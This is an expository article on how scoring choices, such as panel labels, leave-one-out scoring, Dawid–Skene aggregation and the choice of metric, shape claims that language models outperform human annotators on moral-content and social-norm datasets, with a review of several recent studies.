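None of these ways of reaching the majority answer corrects a mistake that most people make. Suppose each person's rating is the true value plus an error b that everyone shares and a personal error e. If the personal errors are independent and average zero, averaging n people's ratings divides the variance from personal errors by n but leaves b unchanged. With yes/no labels, if 70% of annotators make the same mistake, a model that gives the majority answer makes it every time.

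Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share "common misconceptions" about the information they use, a model of them will use a poor strategy too. In his own data, the model of the psychologists' average rating had a correlation of 0.33 with the diagnosis, while the best weighted sum of the same 11 scores reached 0.46. Goldberg could detect this shortfall only because he had the diagnoses. The psychologists' model was perfectly consistent and drew on 29 people, so the shortfall came from the weights the psychologists as a group gave the scores.

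## How scoring choices change the human baseline

Without an outside check like Goldberg's diagnoses, researchers measuring a human baseline on a moral dataset must decide whose votes go into the answer key, whether to count the vote of the person they are scoring, and which score to report. In the 100-item example, the same model scores below people when that person's vote is counted and above them when it isn't.

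### Labels from five-person panels

So far the answer key in the example has contained the true modal answers. Suppose the dataset builder instead asks five people about each item and keeps the majority answer. If a share m of the population gives the modal answer, the panel returns it with probability

q = m⁵ + 5m⁴(1 − m) + 10m³(1 − m)²,

which is the chance that at least three of the five give it. This comes to 99.9% for the 50 easiest items, 89.6% for the 30 in the middle and 59.3% for the 20 closest ones, so about 11 of the 100 labels will be the less common answer.

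A model matches the label if both it and the panel give the modal answer, or if neither does. If the model gives the modal answer with probability a and the panel does so with probability q, the probability of a match is aq + (1 − a)(1 − q). The same formula gives the expected score of an annotator who was not on the panel if a is replaced with m, the probability that an individual annotator gives the modal answer.

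The formula doesn't work for a panel member, because their own vote is one of the five that decide the label. If the other four split 2–2, the member's answer becomes the label. This happens on 21% of the middle items and 37% of the closest ones. The panel's average score on an item is the share of its members who voted with the majority, which is 100% after a 5–0 vote, 80% after 4–1 and 60% after 3–2.

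| Items | Modal share | Perfect predictor of the modal answer | Model | Annotator outside the panel | Panel member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 49.9 | 48.9 | 47.4 | 47.5 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 26.9 | 24.5 | 20.9 | 23.3 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 11.9 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 13.8 |
| **100** | | **88.7** | **83.8** | **78.6** | **84.7** |

(Some columns are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

The model scores 5.3 points higher than annotators outside the panel and 0.8 points lower than panel members. Both groups come from the same population and answer in the same way, so the panel members score six points higher only because their votes helped make the labels. More than half of that gain comes from the 20 items with the closest votes, where panel members outscore a perfect predictor of the modal answer.

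Small panels also reduce the model's measured lead over outsiders, which is (a − m)(2q − 1) on each item. The lead was 7 points when the key contained the true modal answers, and it would return to 7 with very large panels. Chance errors in the labels make the lead smaller, so they can't explain an above-human score in this example.

### Leave-one-out scoring

The usual remedy is to score each annotator against a label that the annotator did not help to make:

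1. Remove one annotator's votes from the dataset.
2. For every item this person answered, work out the majority label again from the remaining votes.
3. Score the person against these new labels.
4. Score the model on the same items, against the same new labels.
5. Put the votes back, repeat for the next annotator, and average the results.

Step 4 is easy to overlook. In the example, an annotator scores 77.5% against labels from the other four panel members, if a coin toss settles ties. The model scores 82.2% on those same labels, a lead of 4.7 points. Using the model's 83.8% on the original labels instead would overstate its lead as 6.4 points.

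Both scores fall because the panel is smaller. Four voters who break ties with a coin flip are no more reliable than three, and in the example the four split evenly on about 14% of items.

Scoring each annotator against the others' votes can also give annotators different labels for the same item. Suppose a panel votes 3–2 for yes. If we leave out one of the two annotators who voted no, the others favour yes by 3 to 1, so that annotator is wrong. If we leave out one of the three who voted yes, the others tie and a coin flip decides the label, so that annotator has a 50% chance of being right. The panel's average score on this item is therefore 30%, compared with 60% when everyone's own vote counts. Leaving someone out changes nobody's score after a 5–0 or 4–1 vote, so the drop from 84.7% to 77.5% comes entirely from the roughly 24 items on which the panel splits 3–2.

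Bulla and colleagues used leave-one-out scoring for their moral detection task. Their six annotators had labelled different comments, so they made a separate version of the dataset for each annotator and scored the models on every version. They required at least three annotators per comment and counted a concern as present if at least half of the remaining annotators had marked it. When a comment has three annotators, only two remain, so one mark is enough. If 10% of annotators would mark a comment as expressing loyalty, two people would produce a positive label 19% of the time under this rule. Three people would do so only 2.8% of the time, because two of them would have to mark it. Removing one annotator can therefore make a positive label much more likely, which penalises annotators who mark concerns sparingly.

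### Dawid–Skene aggregation

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, object that the leave-one-out ranking of annotators lacked statistical robustness. They instead use a version of Dawid and Skene's 1979 method for estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers. It assumes that every item has a hidden true label and every annotator has characteristic error rates, such as how often they miss loyalty when it is present and how often they mark it when it is absent.

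Nobody knows the true labels or the annotators' error rates, so the algorithm estimates each from the other. *DAiSEE* (2016), a video dataset whose labels include boredom and confusion, describes the process. The algorithm first estimates the labels, which it can do by majority vote, and calculates each annotator's error rates against that estimate. It then re-estimates the labels using those error rates, and repeats the last two steps until the error rates are low enough or it reaches a set number of rounds.

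In each round, the probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

πₖ × θ₁ₖ × θ₂ₖ × … ,

where πₖ is the estimated frequency of label k, and θⱼₖ is the estimated probability that annotator j would give the answer they gave if k were true. Suppose yes and no are equally common. One annotator, who is right 90% of the time, says yes, and two who are right 60% of the time say no. The odds in favour of yes are 0.9/0.1 = 9 from the first annotator, and each of the others divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. That leaves odds of 4 to 1, so the algorithm labels the item yes with 80% confidence although the majority said no.

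This helps if some annotators are careless. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method over majority voting when annotators have different patterns of error. But the algorithm has no outside information about who is right, so it judges annotators' reliability by their agreement with labels it inferred from everyone's votes. Suppose six of ten annotators share a mainstream view, four share a minority view, and each group votes as a block on contested items. The first labels are the mainstream answers, so the algorithm counts the minority's answers as errors and gives those four annotators less weight in the next round. It ends up assigning a probability of nearly 100% to labels that 40% of the annotators reject.

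The model is too confident here because it assumes that annotators' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption and concedes that the model simplifies reality. The model therefore counts six people who share one opinion as six separate pieces of evidence. It also fits the votes equally well if all the labels are swapped and everyone is usually wrong. Skorski and Landowska deal with this by building in a weak assumption that annotators are right more often than not. This is sensible, but on an item where most people make the same mistake, it leads the algorithm to record the mistake as the truth.

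A related method, GLAD, also estimates how hard each item is. It models the probability of a correct answer as 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. GLAD therefore treats a moral question that divides annotators evenly as a very hard question with one right answer, even though it may not have one.

Researchers can also enter a model's answers as those of an additional annotator. *CROWDLAB* (2022) tests this variant, and Skorski and Landowska scored their language models this way. The model's answers then help determine the labels it is scored against. The human annotators have the same advantage, so the comparison is fair in principle, but the model has a large influence when a text has few other labels. Skorski and Landowska's news dataset has 73,001 annotations for 54,867 texts, so at least two-thirds of the texts had only one human label. If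 the model and that one person disagree, the algorithm favors the label from whichever has the lower estimated error rates, and it has far more answers from the model than from a typical crowdworker. A cleaner design would estimate the labels from people alone before scoring the model.

### Average, best and percentile

After settling the labels, researchers still have to choose whom to compare the model with. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives the example of a model that scores 70 on an exam while three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model is "above human" because the human average is 60, even though two of the three people outscored it.

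Comparing the model with the best annotator avoids this problem but depends more on luck, especially if researchers pick a new best annotator for each category. Bulla and colleagues did that, and their best annotator for Authority had an F1 of 0.67 against GPT-4's 0.25 or less. However, every model's recall in that comparison is a multiple of 0.25, which suggests that only about four comments were labeled positive. The average annotator's score can also depend on how annotators are weighted. For Authority, GPT-4 was ahead of the average when annotators with more data counted for more, but behind when all six counted equally.

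A percentile is imprecise when there are few annotators. Skorski and Landowska's Reddit comments had six trained coders, and the reported percentiles are all multiples of one-seventh, presumably because the model counts as the seventh annotator. The 86th percentile therefore means that one coder did better than the model, and the 100th means that none did. Even a model that would beat only 61% of all the coders one might hire has about a 5% chance of beating all six in a random sample. Their Twitter dataset had 23 coders and the news dataset 654, so those percentiles are better estimates of how the model compares with annotators in general.

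### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1

In detection tasks, people and models tend to make different kinds of error, and the metric determines how much each kind lowers the score. Skorski and Landowska estimate that the average coder missed 55.4% of the Reddit comments that expressed Purity (which they call Sanctity) and wrongly marked 3.7% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, missed 7.9% and wrongly marked 9.5%. If 2% of comments express Purity, roughly the share with a positive majority label in that corpus, these error rates would give the following scores.

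| | Average coder | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.3% | 90.5% |
| F1 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 91% |

The coder has higher accuracy, the two nearly tie on F1, and the model has much higher balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives that the annotator finds and the share of negatives that the annotator correctly leaves unmarked. With 20 positives and 980 negatives in 1,000 comments, one missed positive would lower balanced accuracy as much as 49 false alarms. Balanced accuracy might suit someone who wants to find every relevant comment and check the results by hand. It would be a strange choice for someone who wants to know how common Purity is, because the model would mark about 112 comments when only 20 express it.

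The choice between accuracy and F1 also changes who scores higher when Bulla and colleagues compare people with GPT-4 at deciding whether a comment has any moral content. GPT-4 has the higher accuracy (0.94 against 0.88) but the lower F1 (0.81 against 0.84). This reversal seems to come from the annotator who left most of the moral comments unmarked. On the items used to score that person, the annotator's F1 was 0.67 and GPT-4's only 0.20, although both had accuracies of at least 0.97. A simple average over the other five annotators gives GPT-4 an F1 of about 0.91 and the people 0.82, so the human lead on F1 is probably weak evidence that people do this task better.

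### Which items, and which question

Dropping contested items raises both human and model scores. If the dataset builder in the example keeps an item only when at least four of the five panel members agree, as the ETHICS team did with its short scenarios, about 76 of the 100 items remain. The score of an annotator outside the panel rises from 78.6% to 85.2%, and the model's from 83.8% to 90.9%. The model's lead hardly changes, but measured human accuracy rises by nearly seven points even though the annotators' answers are the same.

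Bulla and colleagues dropped the French politics comments because annotators agreed on them too little. They also dropped comments that some annotators had called non-moral and others had assigned to a moral category. A human baseline from the remaining comments doesn't measure how well people would do on the ones that were hard to label. Skorski and Landowska similarly object that the study's strict majority voting excluded nuanced moral content and kept only the less ambiguous cases.

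The question people answer may matter more than the choice of items. The average annotator in the example dissents from the modal answer on 19 of the 100 items. Some dissenters would give the modal answer if asked what most people think. If the average annotator did so on 8 of the 19 items and made no new mistakes, they would score 89%, higher than the model's 88% on the true modal answers. A study that asks people for their own view and a model for the group's, as the norms study by Strimling and colleagues did, cannot rule out that people would outscore the model if both were asked for the group's view.

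### How many raters a model is worth

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, replace the single human score with a range of panel sizes. They also argue that researchers usually shouldn't score a model against a majority label. If 60% of people say yes to each item in a dataset, a model that always outputs yes will match a random person's answer 60% of the time, but it will score 68% against the majority of a five-person panel and nearly 100% against that of a very large one.

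Scoring against majority labels can even rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose 95% of people agree on one item and 55% agree on each of two others. Model A gives the majority answer only on the first item, and model B only on the other two. B matches two majority labels and A matches one, but A agrees with a random person 62% of the time and B only 38%. Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the model against one rater at a time and averaging the scores if there is no fact of the matter beyond what people think, or if there is one but mistakes on obvious items are worse. Users seem to mind those mistakes more. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed people fictional classifiers that were all 73% accurate, and a mistake lowered a classifier's perceived accuracy less if people also found the item hard.

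To compare a model with panels of raters, researchers set aside one rater for scoring and draw a panel of one, two, three or more from the rest. They combine the panel's answers, check how well they predict the set-aside rater's answers, and repeat this over many draws. Plotting the average score against panel size gives what Resnick and colleagues call a power curve. The model's *rater equivalence*, called survey equivalence in earlier work, is the size of the smallest panel that outscores it.

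In the 100-item example, one annotator agrees with another 74.1% of the time, the majority of three agrees with a further person 77.5% of the time, and the majority of five does so 78.6% of the time. The model's figure is 77.8%, slightly above the majority of three, and the smallest panel that beats it has five people. This comparison is much more informative than "above human", and it also suggests hiring a few more raters as an alternative to using the model.

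A model's rater equivalence depends on how one combines the panel's answers, since a poor method lowers the panel's score and makes the model look better by comparison. The procedure treats the raters' answers as anonymous draws, so it doesn't show whether some people with mainstream views consistently beat the model. A model that always gave the modal answer would score 81% in the example, more than any finite panel, so its rater equivalence would be infinite even if the modal answer were often wrong.

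Resnick and colleagues recommend no method for cases where a true answer exists but nobody has recorded it, because the result depends on whether the model shares the raters' mistakes. Suppose 90% of the labels are correct. A perfect model scores 90% against them. A model that is right only 80% of the time can also score 90%, if it repeats every labelling error and is wrong on another 10% of all items, where the labels are correct.

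### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues propose a test for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and, in their estimate, 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, calculate what share of the other annotators agree with the model, and what share agree with the person left out.
2. Find the fraction of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the fraction on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
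3. Test statistically whether the model's fraction is higher than the person's fraction minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The allowance, ε, is there because models are cheaper than people. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A model can therefore pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it replaces. They recommend setting ε to zero when claiming that a model outperforms people. They tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, on ten datasets with different values of ε. With ε below 0.05, every model failed on all the datasets except one of star ratings for restaurant reviews.

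In the 100-item example, whether the model passes depends heavily on the allowance, ε. With five annotators, the model does at least as well as the person left out on about 94% of items, and the person does at least as well as the model on about 89%. Both figures are high mainly because the two usually give the same answer. The difference is 4.7 points, which matches the model's lead under leave-one-out scoring and has a standard error of about 4 points. The model would pass comfortably with ε at 0.1, but with ε at zero, 100 items would usually be too few to show that it was better than any particular annotator.

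Passing is also easy when one answer is very common. In one of the datasets, 89% of the majority scores for a summary's factual consistency were a 5 out of 5, and a model that always answered 5 would pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels to prevent this. But when annotators disagree strongly, a model is unlikely to pass. Calderon and colleagues recommend developing other methods for inherently subjective tasks, which presumably include many contested moral questions.

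They also prove that the best possible model on their test would give the majority answer on every item if the annotators choose between categories, and the mean if they give ratings. On an item where four of five annotators are wrong, a model that gave the right answer would therefore score lower than each of the four.

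## What the comparisons on moral and norm data found

Three studies from 2025 scored language models and individual people on the same moral or norm data. Two of them, one by Bulla and colleagues and one by Skorski and Landowska, tested the detection of moral concerns in texts. The third, by Strimling and colleagues, tested how closely models can predict people's average ratings of everyday behaviour. In each study, at least one model did better than the average person, but none of the studies used a verdict task.

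### Whether a comment has moral content

Bulla and colleagues used Reddit comments about everyday life from the corpus of Trager and colleagues. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, four open models from Meta and Mistral, and a smaller language classifier, and trained none of them on the corpus. Each model had to decide whether a comment had any moral content and, if so, which of five concerns it expressed. One prompt asked both questions at once, and another asked about the concerns only if the model answered yes to the first question.

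The team compared the models with people using leave-one-out scoring and counted a tie among the remaining annotators as a yes. The table shows the results for the yes/no question, with GPT-4 given the two-step prompt. Each row covers only the comments that one annotator labelled.

| Annotator | Annotator's accuracy | GPT-4's accuracy | Annotator's F1 | GPT-4's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
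| 1 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| **Reported average** | **0.88** | **0.94** | **0.84** | **0.81** |

Bulla and colleagues name Annotator 1 as the best, and this person narrowly beat GPT-4 on both measures. Annotator 2 was level with GPT-4, and Annotator 5 was a little behind. Annotator 0 is the one who left most of the moral comments unmarked, and whose row seems to produce the human lead on F1. (The reported F1 averages are not simple means of the six rows.)

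GPT-4's lead in accuracy comes entirely from Annotators 3 and 4. The other four annotators averaged 0.945 and so did GPT-4 on their comments.

Accuracy and F1 together show what kind of errors these two people made. If h is the share of all comments that an annotator correctly marked as moral, and e is the share they got wrong, then F1 = 2h/(2h + e). For Annotator 4, e is 0.30 and F1 is 0.73, so h is about 0.41. Meta's Llama 2 answered yes to nearly everything under the one-step prompt and had an accuracy of 0.43 on the same comments, so roughly 42% of them must have counted as moral. Annotator 4 therefore found almost all the moral comments, but also marked about half of the remaining comments as moral. By the same calculation, Annotator 3 missed about half of the moral comments and hardly ever marked one that the other annotators had not.

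These two annotators seem to have drawn the line between moral and non-moral in unusual places, one more strictly than most of the group and the other more loosely. Counting ties as a yes makes positive labels more common, which probably hurt Annotator 3's score and helped Annotator 4's. GPT-4 drew the line about where most of the group did, which is enough to beat the annotators' average score without reading the comments more perceptively than Annotators 1 and 2.

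*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) suggests that such lasting differences between annotators are common. It describes a tweet classifier with a component that adjusts predictions to each annotator. The simplest version has only 69 parameters, presumably one for each pairing of 23 annotators with three labels, so it can do little more than record how readily each person uses each label. Even so, it clearly improved predictions of individual annotators' answers.

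GPT-4's result also depends on the prompt. With the one-step prompt, its accuracy was 0.89, barely above the annotators' average of 0.88, and its F1 fell to 0.76. Bulla and colleagues report that it labeled too many comments as moral under that prompt. They did not choose a prompt in advance on separate data, so quoting each model's better result gives the models a small advantage. GPT-3.5 also beat the annotators' average, with an accuracy of 0.91. Mistral 7B, the best open model, reached 0.86.

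The comparison covers only the everyday comments. GPT-4's accuracy against ordinary majority labels was 0.90 on those comments and 0.81 on comments about US politics. Annotators also agreed less about the political comments, so their scores may have been lower too. Bulla and colleagues say the political comments gave comparable insights, but they did not publish the annotators' scores on them.

Skorski and Landowska also scored models on "any moral content", using the whole Reddit corpus and three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. None of them outscored the average coder, who had a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with 74% for Claude, 68% for DeepSeek and 62% for Llama. DeepSeek and Llama ranked below all six coders.

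The prompt may explain much of this. Skorski and Landowska asked the models about the five concerns separately, in a single prompt, and counted a comment as moral if any answer was yes, so false alarms add up. A model that wrongly marks each concern 17% of the time, independently of the others, will mark at least one concern on 1 − 0.83⁵ = 61% of comments that have none. GPT-4 avoided this under the two-step prompt because it answered the general question first.

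On tweets, the same three models ranked near the middle of the annotators, between the 42nd and 54th percentiles. On news texts they ranked at the 95th percentile or higher, but Skorski and Landowska warn that this category is unreliable there. The news annotators recorded only the concerns they found, so an unmarked text might still have moral content.

### Which concern a text expresses

The models did better at identifying specific concerns. In the study by Bulla and colleagues, GPT-4 with the two-step prompt had an overall F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.59 for the annotators, with more weight given to annotators with more data. It led most on Care (0.83 to 0.73) and Purity (0.39 to 0.29) and barely led on Fairness (0.54 to 0.53). With the one-step prompt, GPT-4's overall score was 0.56, below the annotators', but it still led on four of the five concerns.

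Compared with the best annotator for each concern, GPT-4 scored the same on Care, one point higher on Fairness, ten points lower on Loyalty and eleven points lower on Purity. Authority was too rare to judge. Overall, the best annotators scored 0.71 and GPT-4 scored 0.69. Bulla and colleagues suggest that Loyalty, Authority and Purity may be inherently ambiguous, because people also did badly on them.

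Skorski and Landowska had far more data, with about 263,000 annotations of 33,686 tweets, 54,867 news excerpts and 17,885 Reddit comments. They inferred labels with their version of Dawid and Skene's method, then ranked the models among the annotators by balanced accuracy against those labels. Across three models, five concerns and three corpora, the model was at the 75th percentile or higher in 38 of 45 rankings, which supports their summary that models typically rank in the top quarter.

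Most of the exceptions were just below that level, at the 63rd or 71st percentile on tweets. The clearest were for Fairness on Reddit, where DeepSeek and Llama were at the 43rd percentile and four of the six coders outscored them. A fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, appears only in the news results. It ranked between the 45th and 49th percentiles on Loyalty, Authority and Purity, so not every recent model did better than most annotators.

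Averaged over all the concerns and corpora, the models missed 19.4% of the texts that expressed a concern, while people missed 52.7%. The models wrongly marked 16.1% of the texts that did not express the concern, compared with 10.1% for people. This increase in false alarms, which Skorski and Landowska describe as slight, varies widely between corpora. The figures below are averages over the five concerns and, for the models, over the three main models.

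| Corpus | People's misses | Models' misses | People's false alarms | Models' false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 50.6% | 18.2% | 8.5% | 18.7% |
| News | 58.4% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 12.8% |
| Reddit | 49.5% | 15.5% | 5.8% | 17.1% |

On Twitter and Reddit, where the annotators had training, the models missed fewer moral concerns than people did but raised two to three times as many false alarms. The models made fewer errors of both kinds only on the news excerpts, which untrained crowdworkers had labelled. The models outscored the trained annotators because a miss lowers balanced accuracy more than a false alarm does when a concern is rare.

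People also missed more than half of the positives, which is strange because the labels came mostly from people. If the labels had followed the majority, each text with a positive label would have had marks from at least half of its annotators, and the average miss rate would have been around 50% at most. The higher rate suggests that the method labelled many texts positive even though most of their annotators had left them unmarked. This can happen because the method gives heavy weight to a mark from an annotator who rarely makes one. On the news excerpts, the method may also have chosen the model's label over that of the only person who had labelled a text.

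To check whether the annotators' "misses" were really mistakes, Skorski and Landowska selected posts on which the models had found substantially more moral content than the annotators. An independent expert agreed with the models in most cases. In one of the published examples, a commenter asks whether Macron should "dispose of the Algerian dictator" and complains that France did little for the uprisings of 2010–2012. No annotator had marked any moral concern, but Claude marked Care, Fairness and Authority, which seems defensible.

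Claude's labels for another example are harder to accept in full. The commenter accuses a therapist, apparently of passing on something told in confidence, and calls it "immoral and extremely disrespectful". The annotators again marked no moral concerns, which looks like a clear mistake. Claude marked all five, including Purity, on the grounds that the comment treats a therapist's confidentiality as sacred. But a comment can have moral content without expressing all five concerns, and a habit of marking everything would produce false alarms like those in the table.

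The check is evidence that annotators overlook some moral content. It can't show that the models are more accurate overall, because it covered only posts where the models had found more than people did. A fair test would also include posts where people had found more and a random sample of posts where a model had marked a concern, and it would use several experts who didn't know where the labels came from. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of posts or indicate that the expert was unaware of the labels' source, and it leaves the details to a supplement.

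*Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?*, an article about the study published by Landowska's own university, Kozminski, argues that oversensitive models can be useful in content moderation because a missed threat can do more harm than an unnecessary warning. That is a reasonable argument for using such a model as a first filter, though it doesn't make the extra marks correct. The article also cautions that a model's sensitivity to moral language does not mean it has values. Skorski and Landowska have some stake in the subject because they are developing Moralytics, a platform for measuring and adjusting that sensitivity.

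### Predicting average ratings of everyday behaviour

The most striking "above human" result comes from the norms study by Strimling and colleagues. They compared the errors of four models with those of 555 US participants on 555 everyday scenarios. The participants were recruited online to balance gender, age, political ideology and education. The researchers queried GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and the other three models that August.

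| Model | Average error (0–9 scale) | Participants outperformed | Participants outperformed, estimates rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

Even with rounded estimates, every model was closer to the average ratings than at least 96% of participants.

Two possible problems with the scoring turn out to be minor. Participants rated different sets of 50 scenarios, and some sets may have been easier than others, but the results hardly changed when the researchers compared each participant with the models on that participant's own 50 scenarios. Participants' own ratings also counted towards the averages. This favoured the participants, so it can't explain the models' lead, and with about 40 ratings per scenario it reduced a participant's error by only about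 2.5%.

GPT-5 was less accurate than the older GPT-4.5 by this measure, but its estimates had the strongest correlation with the human averages. They accounted for 91% of the variance between scenarios, compared with 89% for GPT-4.5 and 82% for Claude. The two measures can differ because adding one point to every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged but make most of the errors larger. GPT-5 may have been slightly better at predicting which behaviours people find more appropriate than others, but worse at predicting the ratings themselves. A newer model will therefore not necessarily beat more people on this test.

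A much bigger problem is that only the models had to estimate the average. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference, though they also wrongly describe the prompt as presenting "the exact task given to human participants". To defend the comparison, they cite research on pluralistic ignorance, which they take to show that people routinely try to infer what others think. But pluralistic ignorance usually means that people infer it wrongly, so participants might not have come much closer to the average if the researchers had asked them to predict it. The study shows only that the models' estimates were a better guide to average US opinion than nearly any one person's own opinion.

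The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Across the 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' signed errors (how far each estimate was too high or too low) ranged from 0.29 for GPT-5 and Claude to 0.60 for GPT-4.5 and Gemini. A little of this correlation comes from the human data, because the average of 40 ratings is itself slightly off, which shifts every model's measured error in the same direction. With a typical standard error of 0.32, that would produce a correlation of only about 0.1, so most of the overlap must come from the models.

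This limits the gain from combining models. If the four models' errors were independent and about equally large, averaging their estimates would halve the typical error. With an average correlation of about 0.49, it would reduce the error by only about a fifth. Agreement between several models is therefore weak evidence that they are right about what people think.

All four models overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies, by between 1.5 and 3 points. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and books may show such kisses more often than they show people nearby being annoyed by them. All four also underestimated how acceptable people find mumbling there, by between 2 and 3 points, perhaps because "mumbling" sounds bad in general, even though it may be the most considerate way to talk in a cinema.

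Strimling and colleagues' main example is reading in church, whose average rating GPT-4.5 had badly underestimated. Claude's estimate of 2.35 and Gemini's of 4.92 were also below the average of 6.43. The researchers think the models took the phrase to mean private reading during a service, while participants thought of hymns, prayers and scripture. They suggest that resolving such ambiguities may require experience of how people behave in a place, but admit that this is speculative.

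GPT-5's estimate makes the explanation less convincing. It put the rating for reading in church at about 8, which was 1.62 points too high, so a model that had learned from text could evidently treat the behavior as appropriate. The models also differed on reading in class. Claude was too low by 5.74 points and Gemini by 4.86, but GPT-5 was off by only 0.19. Some of the large errors therefore look like faults of particular models, while others, such as the one about kissing, appear in all four. The study covers only US norms, and Strimling and colleagues expect that the models might do less well for culturally distant societies.

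### Where models trailed people

An earlier study found that models were worse than people at detecting moral judgments. For *EMONA*, Lei, Miah and colleagues (2024) had five annotators mark the events in news articles that the author, or someone the author quotes, judges morally. In the sentence "The time for empty talk is over", for example, the talk is an event labelled Cheating. On 25 articles that all five annotators had labelled, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

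Pairs of annotators had an average kappa of 0.53 on whether an event carried a moral judgment, while GPT-4 averaged 0.47 with the annotators. For sorting the judgment into one of ten categories, the averages were 0.72 and 0.55. GPT-3.5's kappa was about 0.41 on both tasks. In the 100-item example, the model that beat the average annotator on majority labels also agreed with individual annotators more than they agreed with one another. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators in this study less than they agreed with one another, so it would probably have scored below the average annotator against the majority labels.

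The annotators had an advantage because they had discussed the task over several rounds until they agreed well enough, while GPT-4 had only a prompt. Longformer, a much smaller model that Lei and colleagues trained on the dataset, outscored GPT-4 at identifying moral events (an F1 of 63.6 against 60.1) and at classifying them (39.5 against 30.8), so learning the project's conventions evidently helped. The language models in this study date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

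In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) tested five more recent models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, on German texts, using seven prompts. A passage counts as a "moralization" if it uses a moral value to support a demand. "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals" qualifies, while a neutral report of research on child poverty does not. On 1,584 test passages, the best combination of model and prompt had an accuracy of 80% and an F1 of 0.78, averaged over the two answers.

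Three experts from the project and two student assistants also labelled 150 of these passages, using the same detailed prompts as the models. The students called 23–24% of the passages moralizing, the experts 38% on average, and the models 59%. The experts also agreed with one another more than the students or the models did. Becker and colleagues found that the models often reacted to words such as "duty" or "responsibility" even where a text used them neutrally. The models also missed implied demands, and the paper concludes that people, especially experts, recognised more of these.

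This seems plausible for the experts but, judging by the figures, not for the students. The corpus's final labels count 73 of the 150 passages as moralizations. A student who marked 24% of the passages marked 36, and so missed at least 37 moralizations. Even if all 36 marks were correct, the student's accuracy would be about 75%, below the 80% that the best models reached on the full test set. An expert who marked 38% could have reached 89%. Becker and colleagues do not report individual accuracies, so it isn't clear how close the experts came to that. The final labels also follow the project's own definition of moralizing, which is broader than the everyday one and which the experts had worked with for more than a year. Whether the models trailed people on this corpus therefore depends on whether they are compared with the experts or the students.

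## When agreement with the majority shows greater accuracy

These comparisons all score people and models by their agreement with pooled labels, so they can show who came closer to the truth only if the pooled labels are usually true. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have true answers. Suppose for now that they do, and that every item has a *true label*, the correct answer whatever the panel said. High agreement with the majority could then be evidence of accuracy, because pooled judgments are often better than individual ones.

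Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, retell the best-known example. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 people at an English agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox. Someone had weighed the ox, so Galton could compare the guesses with its actual weight of 1,198 pounds. The median guess, 1,207 pounds, was off by less than 1%, while the average individual was much further off.

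### Condorcet's jury theorem

For yes/no questions, the standard argument that majorities are wise is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, it has three conditions:

1. One of the two answers is correct, and the vote doesn't make it so.
2. Every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half.
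3. Whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are.

The majority of an odd number of voters then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

If five independent judges are each right 70% of the time, at least three of them are right with probability

0.7⁵ + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 10(0.7³)(0.3²) ≈ 0.84.

The same calculation gives a panel's chance of returning the modal answer, but here 0.7 is the chance of being right rather than the share of people who give that answer. The theorem applies only when the two match.

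Under these conditions, an above-human score shows greater accuracy. A model that always matched the five judges' majority would be right 84% of the time, 14 percentage points more than the average judge. A model that matched only 90% of the labels would still be right about 77% of the time, as long as its misses were unrelated to the panel's mistakes.

The chance that a majority label is right also depends on the size of the majority, which the label doesn't record. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the chance that a unanimous panel of K is right as 1/(1 + (q/p)ᴷ), where q is 1 − p. For the five judges this is 98.6%. After a 3–2 vote it is only 70%, the same as for a single judge, because two of the votes for the winning side cancel against the two on the other side.

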